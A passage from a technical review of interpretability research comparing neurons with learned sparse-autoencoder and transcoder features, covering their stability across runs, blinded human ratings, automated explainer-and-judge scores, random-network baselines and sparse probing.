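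Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the space they covered together in one SAE contained most of the unstable features in others. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. The ordinary features recurred almost every time, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker because the unstable features there covered the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and agreement on such a large space is much less informative than agreement on a plane.

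Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their firing less often. Many of the unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words. These results are compatible with either explanation, since a model can represent something real that has little effect on most predictions.

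Some transcoder features seem to combine neurons in a useful way. The Gemma neuron that fires on both "red" and "transparent" is the main component of two features in one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders. The strongest activations of both features are all on "red". Four neurons together approximate the decoder of one of these features with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the "red" and "transparent" neuron alone. Two of the other three neurons respond to color words and to words that sound like "red". A dictionary of individual neurons would not contain such a feature. But the transcoder has two nearly identical "red" features, both active on the same prompt, which suggests that it could have divided the concept differently.

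Another experiment by Shabalin and Piotrowski shows that an MLP can preserve a neuron's function without closely matching its weights. They trained new MLPs to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. An MLP of the same width reproduced 73 percent of the original neurons with a similarity above 0.7, although a perfect copy was possible. An MLP a quarter as wide closely copied far fewer. It also preserved the function of about 7 percent of the original neurons without closely matching their weights, for example by using several punctuation neurons to replace one that detected an opening parenthesis.

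The artifact explanation fits TopK transcoders best, since most of their other features don't recur and many stay close to their random starting directions. The evidence about JumpReLU transcoders is mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the Jacobian test only on this type, and the other features did badly, but tens of thousands of features in their JumpReLU transcoders recur without matching a neuron. Each explanation may be true of some features in the same dictionary. To tell which explanation applies, researchers would need to compare the spaces that groups of transcoder features cover in different runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that some of their inconsistent features may divide up a continuous curve, but they did not test this.

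Results about transcoders may not apply to SAEs on the residual stream. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of a block of neurons, so researchers can check whether its features copy those neurons and whether its Jacobian matches the block's. The residual stream has no neurons. Each neuron's output vector is a direction in the stream, but the stream also carries token embeddings and the outputs of attention blocks. An SAE feature could therefore represent something the model uses without resembling any single neuron's output.

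SAEs trained on the MLP's output are an intermediate case, since that output is still a sum of neuron vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two of these SAEs with different seeds on Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as matching a neuron if its encoder and decoder both had similarity above 0.5 to the neuron's output vector. About 4 percent of features matched a neuron, and they accounted for 19 percent of activations. Of these features, 83 percent recurred in the other SAE, compared with 1.2 percent of the rest.

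## Interpretability judged by people

A learned feature can recur in every training run and still make no sense to anyone. The most direct test of the fourth premise, that learned features are more interpretable than neurons, is to show people both kinds of unit.

A person who calls a unit interpretable might mean that they see something in common among the examples that activate it, even if they can't name it. They might also mean that they can describe the pattern, or predict whether the unit will activate on a new example. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that a unit is interpretable if a person understands it well enough to tell the examples that activate it from those that don't, even without a description.

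One study tested whether people could interpret 56 features chosen from those learned from a small language model. The researchers themselves read five short passages at a time, four that activated a feature and one that did not, and tried to identify the one that did not. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the four came from the feature's strongest activations. About one feature in seven scored below 30 percent.

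*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested whether five medical experts could use written descriptions of learned features to predict whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so accuracy might be much lower for a typical feature.

Neither test included neurons. A score of 65 percent can't show that learned features are an improvement unless we know how neurons would score on the same task.

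### One rater and 162 units

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared the interpretability of neurons and learned features, using their one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and its dictionary of 4,096 entries. They first set aside 460 entries that never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored a sample of 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which.

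To avoid the SoLU study's reliance on strong activations, the researchers showed Jermyn examples from each unit's whole range of activation. They divided the range between zero and the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals, each against an overall interpretation of its unit.

One learned feature, which responds to Arabic script, shows why the range of activation strengths matters. Arabic script makes up 98 percent of the tokens that activate the feature strongly but only 25 percent of those that barely activate it.

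The scoring rubric had five parts:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the most active tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, whether the unit's effect on them is clearly different in size | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because a unit can earn the single point only if it loses at least one point in the row above. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval of a learned feature scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, though they called this threshold very subjective.

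A gap of 12 points out of 14 is too large to be a slight bias. But the scores came from one person, who had also helped write the rubric. The three SoLU raters had disagreed considerably about ordinary neurons, so a different rater might have given noticeably different scores. Blinding may also have been imperfect, because learned features usually fire on a narrower range of text than neurons, and someone who had worked on the project might have recognized them.

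A neuron that scores 0 is unexplained but not necessarily polysemantic. The rubric also requires a single interpretation, so a neuron with two functions gets no credit even if each function is easy to describe.

Features can score well on the rubric while revealing little about what the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues trained another dictionary on a copy of the model whose weights they had shuffled, which destroyed what it had learned. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". These features are easy to describe, consistent and very specific, so they could score 11 points even if their effects on the output made no sense. The researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for the rest, which suggests that the original dictionary did reflect the model's training. The evidence would be stronger if Jermyn had also scored features from the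 shuffled model, without knowing where they came from.

The study also used a very small model, whose 512 neurons had to handle all the varied text in the Pile. The claims from 2026 that most neurons have one main function concern models with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so both results could be right.

### A choice between two images

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 481 participants recruited online and two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. In a task adapted from Borowski and colleagues, participants had to recognize a pattern and find it in a new image, but didn't have to describe it.

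In each trial, the right side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated a unit, and the left side showed nine that activated it least. Two more images appeared in the middle, and the participant chose the one that seemed to share the pattern of the images on the right. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Each person did nine practice trials and then 40 trials with different units. Half of the conditions used neurons and half used dictionary directions, and each participant saw only one type of unit.

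The researchers chose 80 neurons from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron they collected the 2,500 images that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least. The nine images on the right came from the top 150.

The researchers compared each neuron with one of the ten dictionary directions that matrix factorization had found in the layer's activations on the neuron's top 300 images. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. They then reranked the neuron's 2,900 images by how strongly each activated this direction, and used the new ranking to choose images for the trials.

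The first experiment had a flaw that Colin and colleagues call a semantic confound, which also affected earlier studies with this task. In one trial, the images on the left made it obvious that the neuron was not a monkey detector. A participant could choose the right answer by ruling out monkeys, without knowing what the neuron did detect.

For the second experiment, they looked up the categories of the images on the right and searched the 400 weakest images for nine from the same categories. If there weren't enough, they used broader categories from a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped from both conditions. For the third experiment, they repeated the procedure with VGG16.

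| Experiment | Network | Control for categories | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. These figures come from the 392 people who completed the experiments successfully. The study's total of 16,835 responses apparently includes responses from people who failed the checks, since it equals 35 for each of the 481 people recruited.

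Because guessing gives 50 percent, the accuracies make both types of unit look clearer than they are. If people either recognize the pattern or guess, the 76.2 percent accuracy for neurons means participants recognized the pattern in about 52 percent of trials, and the 85.1 percent for dictionary directions means about 70 percent. By this estimate, the directions were a substantial improvement in the second experiment, but people still understood the neurons about half the time. In the language model, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

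Accuracy on dictionary directions rose with depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that dictionaries help more in deeper layers. This may be true, but a significant correlation can be close in size to one that isn't significant. A rough test of the difference between the correlations, treating the two sets of 80 units as independent, gives no clear result for either network.

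ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when judged by dictionary directions, at 85.1 to 81.5 percent, but the two networks did not differ significantly when judged by neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, whose directions align less closely with single neurons.

### What the image study compared

The participants had no reason to favor either type of unit, and every trial had a correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on a rater's idea of what counts as interpretable. The researchers also estimated how sensitive the network's output was to each unit, to check that they weren't comparing important neurons with unimportant directions. In ResNet50 the two types had about the same influence, and in VGG16 the dictionary directions had slightly more.

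The matching was also uneven because the procedure keeps only one of the ten directions that the factorization produces. Suppose a neuron responds to cats and to cars. Its top images are a mixture, so the task is hard. The factorization might produce one direction for cats and another for cars, and the procedure keeps whichever is more common. If that is the cat direction, participants see only cats and do well. This shows that the layer contains a cleaner direction than the neuron. But some of the nine discarded directions may be hard to interpret, so the study can't establish how interpretable a whole dictionary is.

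Dictionary directions might also do better than neurons even if the neurons are monosemantic. Several neurons could each respond to dogs but make different mistakes. A direction that adds them together would pick out dogs more reliably than any of them alone, just as an average of several measurements is usually more accurate than one.

The researchers might have done just as well with a simpler method, sorting each neuron's top images into groups and showing participants the largest group. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automatic measure of interpretability to compare related methods. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher than neurons, but directions from k-means clustering scored higher still.

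The study also used only strong activations. If Bricken and colleagues are right that weak activations reveal which neurons are polysemantic, a test over the full range of activations might show a larger advantage for dictionaries. But learned features also become less consistent at weak activations, so the advantage could shrink instead.

Most importantly, the study didn't test a large sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary has to describe a layer's response to any input. The dictionaries it tested had ten entries each and described 300 images already selected using a single neuron. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorization partly because sparse autoencoders are less stable, and they leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work. When they looked through the trials, they also found that their control had only partly removed the semantic confound.

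### Other comparisons with unlearned units

*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) compared sparse autoencoders with raw coordinates well before 2023. It trained the autoencoders on word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that represent the meanings of words. Crowd workers saw the four words with the highest values on one dimension, plus an intruder, and tried to pick out the intruder. They succeeded 23 to 26 percent of the time with the original vectors, hardly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, and 68 to 75 percent of the time with the autoencoder's dimensions. All three workers agreed on 47 to 48 percent of the questions about the autoencoder, compared with 18 to 22 percent for the original vectors.

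This is a very large improvement, but over a weak baseline. The coordinates of a word vector don't each pass through a nonlinearity, so there is less reason to expect them to mean anything than there is for neurons.

The same problem probably affects *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which asked people to rate how interpretable units from the language model Pythia-70M were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen "neurons" averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen learned features averaged 52.8. The dictionaries described the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, so the "neurons" were probably coordinates of those vectors, not hidden units of an MLP.

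The ratings also covered the 30 units that mattered most for particular tasks. In a task about classifying biographies, learned features averaged 81.5 and "neurons" 36.0. For subject-verb agreement, the averages were 62.3 and 30.2. Choosing important units helped the learned features much more than the "neurons". This is encouraging because researchers explaining a behavior will mostly look at important units.

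The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and many had probably heard that learned features were supposed to be clearer. The paper's account of the ratings doesn't mention blinding or give a measure of agreement. It reports that raters tended to describe units by topic, such as politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A unit with a clear grammatical function could therefore receive an unfairly low rating.

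In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) had blinded experts judge learned features and raw neurons from ESM, a model trained on protein sequences. The experts called the learned features interpretable more often than the neurons. This is useful support from another field, but a unit that makes sense to a biologist may be easier to recognize than one that tracks an abstract property of text.

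Other blinded studies have compared dictionaries with each other but not with neurons. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), twelve raters judged a total of 342 features from two language models, and *Jumping Ahead* (2024) found that people rated three types of sparse autoencoder about equally. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of sparse autoencoders in vision research often have no human participants. They regard the evidence on how interpretable learned features are as inconclusive.

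### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare neurons with learned features from the same MLP layer of a current language model, using a dictionary that covers the whole layer and counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Researchers would draw both samples at random, report how many dictionary entries they excluded, and weight the results by how often each unit fires. Some entries fire far more often than others, as copies of neurons do in many transcoders, so an unweighted average would mostly describe features that rarely fire.

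Raters should see every unit in the same format, because presentation affects the scores. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), human and AI raters scored pictures that three methods had generated for the same 100 learned features. Both groups gave one method's pictures higher scores.

The examples shown to raters should cover the whole range of activation, and raters should have to predict activations on passages they haven't seen. The passages that don't activate the unit should be near misses, not random text. Learned features often respond to something narrow, so the passages that activate them are especially easy to tell apart from random text, and using random text would favor the dictionary.

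Several people with no stake in the result should judge each unit. People can agree quite well. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated interpretations of 40 learned features with a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But raters can agree and still be wrong. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which two of the authors judged features together, warns that raters may see explanations that aren't there. A fair test would therefore include random directions and features from a model with shuffled weights, to measure how often raters see such explanations.

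If neurons do worse, researchers could also test why by giving some raters two or three descriptions of each neuron instead of one. If the extra descriptions made predictions much better, the neurons would be polysemantic but still understandable. If they didn't help, the neurons would remain unexplained, and there would be stronger evidence that people can learn something from a dictionary that they couldn't learn from neurons.

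None of this would be very expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowd workers 5 cents, plus 1 cent in fees, for each judgment of about 15 seconds. At that price, testing 200 neurons and 200 learned features with 20 trials each and three raters per trial would cost $1,440. Passages of text take longer to read, but even at ten times the price, the test would cost less than $15,000.

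## Interpretability scored by language models

People can judge a few hundred neurons and learned features, but a dictionary can have millions of entries, so researchers have language models do most of the judging. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI started this in 2023 by having GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and found a good explanation for only a small share of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) made the method much cheaper. They estimated that explaining a million learned features would cost $200, and that checking the explanations would cost roughly $6,000 to $7,000 with either of the two tests they recommend.

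These scores are important to the fourth premise. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the scores are a large part of why the field moved from neurons to learned dictionaries.

### How the scores work

Researchers run the network on a large collection of text and record where each unit is active. An "explainer" model then reads some of the passages that activate a unit and writes a short explanation. A "judge" model uses the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other passages, and the unit's score depends on how accurate the predictions are. Paulo and colleagues collected activations on 10 million tokens and showed the explainer 40 passages per unit, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. Both models were usually Llama 3.1 70B.

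There are four common tests:

| Test | What the judge does | Score with a useless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimates the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the estimates and the true activations. | About 0 |
| Detection | Decides whether each passage activates the unit. | About 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the unit. | About 0.5 |
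| Sorting | Reads ten passages for each of two units and decides which unit a new passage belongs to. | Not applicable (guessing gives 0.5) |

Sorting is the only one of the four that doesn't need an explanation, because the judge works directly from examples.

The same unit can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a learned feature whose explanation was about verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognize the right verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every passage contains such verbs. A feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily recognize a web address but couldn't tell which part of it would activate the feature.

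Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well explanations of 81 features fit passages that activated those features. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough to make the scores useful for comparing large groups of units, but not for deciding whether a particular unit is interpretable.

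### A neuron with three topics

Suppose a neuron fires equally often on chess, cooking and Korean text, but its explanation mentions only chess. The researchers run a detection test on 300 passages that activate the neuron, 100 for each topic, and 300 that don't. A perfect judge picks out the 100 chess passages and misses the other 200. Its recall, the share of activating passages it finds, is 1/3. It also correctly rejects all 300 passages in which the neuron is silent. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates:

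(1/3 + 1) / 2 = 0.67

A learned feature that fires only on chess would score 1.0 with the same explanation.

The lower score doesn't prove that the neuron is polysemantic. A neuron for cars would also score 0.67 if its explanation mentioned only sports cars and these made up a third of its activations. The lower score also doesn't prove that the neuron is hard to understand, since the explanation "chess, cooking or Korean text" would raise the score to 1.0. The explainer's instructions can make such an explanation less likely. For example, Paulo and colleagues told theirs to keep explanations short and not to list possible interpretations.

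The score depends just as much on which passages the researchers test. If the neuron's strongest activations are all on passages about chess and the researchers test only those, the neuron scores 1.0 with the original explanation.

The same neuron would probably do well on a sorting test even if the passages came from its whole range. The judge sees ten of the neuron's passages, and the chance that none of them shares the new passage's topic is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent. With 30 equally common topics, the chance would be 71 percent, and the judge would often have to guess. A sorting test can therefore miss polysemanticity in a neuron with a few clear topics, although it should detect it in a neuron with many topics or vague ones.

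### Learned features against neurons

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scores to compare SAE features with single coordinates, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, all in the residual stream of a small language model. They scored 150 units of each kind. One of the older methods, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which activations vary most. The other, independent component analysis, finds directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible.

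SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the last layer they were barely better than the other methods. Their scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary averaged 0.31, with scores from −0.11 to 0.57. The main comparison didn't include neurons because the residual stream has none.

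Paulo and colleagues did score neurons. They counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 most active on a token, which makes neurons sparser and so more like learned features. These are median scores:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 learned features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 learned features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
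| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 learned features (MLP) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

If the judge never wrongly predicted an activation, a detection score of 0.74 would mean that the explanation covered 48 percent of the activating passages, and a score of 0.59 would mean that it covered 18 percent. Explanations of Llama's neurons scored hardly better than random explanations. The neurons are gated, so any test that treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as one unit would lower their scores.

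Learned features also had an advantage because they fired less often, and the text that activates a rarely firing unit is usually easier to tell apart from random text. Fewer than 60 features were active at a time, so the average feature in a dictionary of 262,000 fired on less than 0.023 percent of tokens. When 32 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer are kept per token, the average neuron fires on 0.22 percent of tokens, about ten times as often. To match the dictionary, the researchers would have had to keep only about three neurons per token.

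Rarity alone can't explain the gap, however. Paulo and colleagues also scored a dictionary of random directions with similar sparsity, about 50 active at a time, and it reached only 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection.

Some types of dictionary are also easier to explain than others. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs that reconstruct an MLP's output. It also tested "skip transcoders", which have an extra linear connection from input to output, so the dictionary doesn't have to reproduce the linear part of the MLP's computation. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the SAE scored 75 percent on fuzzing, the transcoder 85 percent and the skip transcoder 86 percent. Allowing 64 active features lowered the SAE's score to 72 percent. The study had no neuron baseline, so it doesn't show how much any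 of these dictionaries improves on neurons.

### Strong activations or the whole range

An explainer that reads only a unit's strongest activations tends to write a narrow explanation. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a learned feature that fires on buffers. The explainer described it as the concept of something that separates or protects when it saw only the strongest examples. With examples from the whole range of activations, its explanation also included things such as the word "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

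Sampling examples from a wider range of activations can also lead to a worse explanation. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explanation based on the whole range was a vague remark about prepositions and articles and scored 0.54 on detection, while the explanation based on the strongest examples scored 0.89. On average, though, sampling from ten bands of activation was slightly better when tested across the whole range, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 compared with 0.73 for the strongest examples. A test on strong activations alone would not have shown that explanations based on the strongest examples were missing anything.

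Shabalin and Piotrowski found that how neurons compare with transcoder features can also depend on the choice of examples. They ran sorting tests on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 500 trials per setting. They tested neurons against other neurons, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and transcoder features against other transcoder features. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the judge was given the ten passages that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when it was given one passage from each of ten activation bands.

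Two or three clear topics per neuron would not easily produce such a drop, because the examples given to the judge would nearly always include one on the right topic. The weaker activations probably cover more topics or are harder to recognize. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters, which suggests that at least some of the variety is real polysemanticity.

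However, the "whole range" of a neuron depends on a cutoff that the researchers choose. In this study, a neuron counted as active only if it was among the *k* strongest in its layer. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 increases the share of tokens on which the average signed neuron is active from 0.16 to 0.63 percent, and all the added activations are weaker than those already included. Neurons did worse in the sorting test as *k* increased.

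A transcoder feature has its own cutoff, which can be stricter. In the same layer, features that copy a neuron typically fire only about a third as often as the neuron does with *k* = 32. Such a feature could outscore the neuron it copies just by not firing on the neuron's weaker activations. Researchers would have to rerun the test with both kinds of unit at the same firing rate to find out how much of the gap comes from better directions.

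### Keeping only the strongest neurons

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a stricter cutoff. They compared dictionaries with all the neurons in an MLP layer, and then with only the ten most active neurons on each token. An explainer described each unit and a judge predicted whether it would be active on new text. These are the average scores for a middle layer of two models:

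| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | Not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons in a random network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Removing the neurons' weaker activations closed about 85 percent of the gap between neurons and SAE features in both models. The remaining difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The neurons' directions didn't change, so most of the SAE's apparent advantage in this test came from its sparsity.

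The ten neurons were about as easy to explain as the SAE's features, but this sparse description left out most of what the layer does. The neurons explained only 16 percent of the variance in the Gemma layer's output, while the SAE explained 70 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones for Llama 3.1 8B. Paulo and colleagues found that the 32 most active neurons scored barely above chance, while Ye and colleagues found the ten most active nearly matched an SAE. Ye and colleagues' stricter cutoff probably accounts for some of the difference. The two studies' scores also have different baselines. Random explanations scored 0.51 in the first study, while neurons in a random network scored about 0.66 in the second. A test can have a high baseline if most of its passages don't activate the unit. For example, if 10 of 14 passages didn't activate it, a judge that always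 predicted no activation would be right 71 percent of the time.

Ye and colleagues also ran a small human check, in which one of them looked at the ten strongest passages for 50 units of each kind without knowing which kind they were. The annotator found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, 32 of the 50 neurons with the top-ten cutoff, 35 of the SAE features and 23 of the transcoder features. Of the 27 transcoder features with a clear pattern, 16 responded to something superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

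One annotator could make sense of only 30 percent of the SAE features, although the dictionary's average automatic score was 0.78. This shows how much human and automatic ratings of the same dictionary can differ, but one person's judgment is weak evidence about which kind of unit is best.

### Better explanations for neurons

A neuron can also score badly because its explanation is poor. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, tried to fix this for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate explanations for positive and negative activations. Their explainer wrote 25 explanations for each, and a judge model they had trained for the task picked the one with the highest simulation score.

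An explainer wrote five explanations for one neuron in the last layer. Four of them, which described things like technical terms, official documentation and capital letters, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth correctly identified word fragments such as "ab" and "stab" and scored 0.86. Someone who had tried only one of the other four might have called the neuron uninterpretable.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic explanations averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for explanations by a human expert, who made about three attempts per neuron. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. Training the judge raised the scores considerably, and Choi and colleagues warn that a trained judge may learn links between explanations and activations that people wouldn't recognize. Even the lower scores are well above the 0.151 average that Bills and colleagues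 reported for GPT-2 XL, but the model and test passages also differed, so better explanations may not account for the whole increase.

These neurons scored higher for interpretability than SAE features, but their test was easier. Their simulation score was 0.38, while Paulo and colleagues, in the 2025 comparison of SAEs and transcoders, reported 0.34 for SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B, with the same 70B model as the judge. The neuron test used each neuron's 20 strongest passages and five random ones, so a judge could do well by telling very high activations from near-zero ones. The SAE test used only activating passages, spread over the whole range. The neurons were also scored with the best of 25 explanations.

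Learned features might gain less than neurons from extra effort spent on explanations. When Paulo and colleagues tried different explainers on SAE features, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 for an 8B model, 0.76 for the 70B model, and 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person. If explanations of features are already close to the best available while explanations of neurons can still improve, the gap should shrink as explainers get better. Much more effort is now practical. In 2026, for example, Tigges and colleagues used agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it.

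Better explanations of a neuron's strong activations can still miss its other roles. For example, people using a tool based on these explanations found neurons described as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A feature can get a high interpretability score even if the network it comes from was never trained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. The result for the smallest model fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish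 a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Text itself has structure that a random network can preserve. Each token has its own fixed vector at the input, even if that vector is random. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few feature directions, written *x* = *Dz*, where *D* contains the directions and *z* their strengths. A layer that multiplies the input by random weights *W* produces

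*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

Only the directions change, not the strengths, so an SAE can still find features that fire on particular tokens. A nonlinearity complicates this, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs could make word vectors easier to describe sparsely. When they replaced each token's vector with new random noise each time the token appeared, the fuzzing scores fell almost to chance.

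The features from trained and random networks differed in a way the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is zero if a feature fires on only one token, and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Bricken and colleagues had found similar single-token features after shuffling a model's weights, and such features are easy to explain whatever the network has learned.

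The result from Heap and colleagues means that a high average score doesn't by itself show that a dictionary has found learned features, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. It also makes comparisons with neurons harder to interpret, because part of an SAE's advantage may come from single-token features that it would also have found in a random network. Researchers could measure this by scoring both neurons and SAE features in a random version of the same model. The table from Ye and colleagues has such a baseline for neurons but not for SAEs.

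Other studies randomize the dictionary instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. When they replaced a model's activations with reconstructions from these SAEs, its predictions were only modestly worse than with fully trained SAEs. SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points did about as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better.

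This is consistent with the score of 0.55 for the random dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested, because that dictionary had a random encoder as well as a random decoder. If only the decoder is random, the encoder can still learn when each entry should fire. Detection, fuzzing, simulation and sorting all depend on when a unit fires, not on the direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction. An entry could therefore have a clear explanation and a high score even if its decoder direction were close to random.

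## Tests with labelled concepts

With explanation-based scores, researchers start from a unit and try to work out what it responds to. They can also start from a concept, label texts by whether the concept is present, and look for a unit whose activations match the labels. This method doesn't use an explainer, so a unit can't score badly just because a language model described it poorly. But the labels cover only the concepts somebody thought of, and a unit may also respond to things that never appear in the test.

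### Sparse probing

The most common test of this kind is sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues used to find their phrase neurons. It limits a classifier, called the probe, to *k* units. Researchers usually choose these units by comparing each unit's average activation on texts with and without the concept and keeping the *k* with the largest differences.

The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen text with the concept than to a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

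The probe's score depends heavily on the choice of texts without the concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If those texts are the names of other people, a neuron for politics in general could score just as well. If they are random words, so could a neuron that responds to any person.

A concept that takes several units to detect may combine simpler concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports, so a probe for living female soccer players might fail with one neuron but succeed with three.

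### Results on 113 tasks

If learned features are close to the concepts a model uses, probes built from them should work well, especially when there is little training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They mainly used the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B and compared probes on 16 or 128 SAE features with five ordinary methods that could use the whole activation vector.

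For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. SAE probes were the best option on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

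This is evidence against the practical value of SAEs for classification, but it doesn't show that neurons are as good as learned features. The ordinary probes combined thousands of coordinates, and the study included no probes limited to a few neurons.

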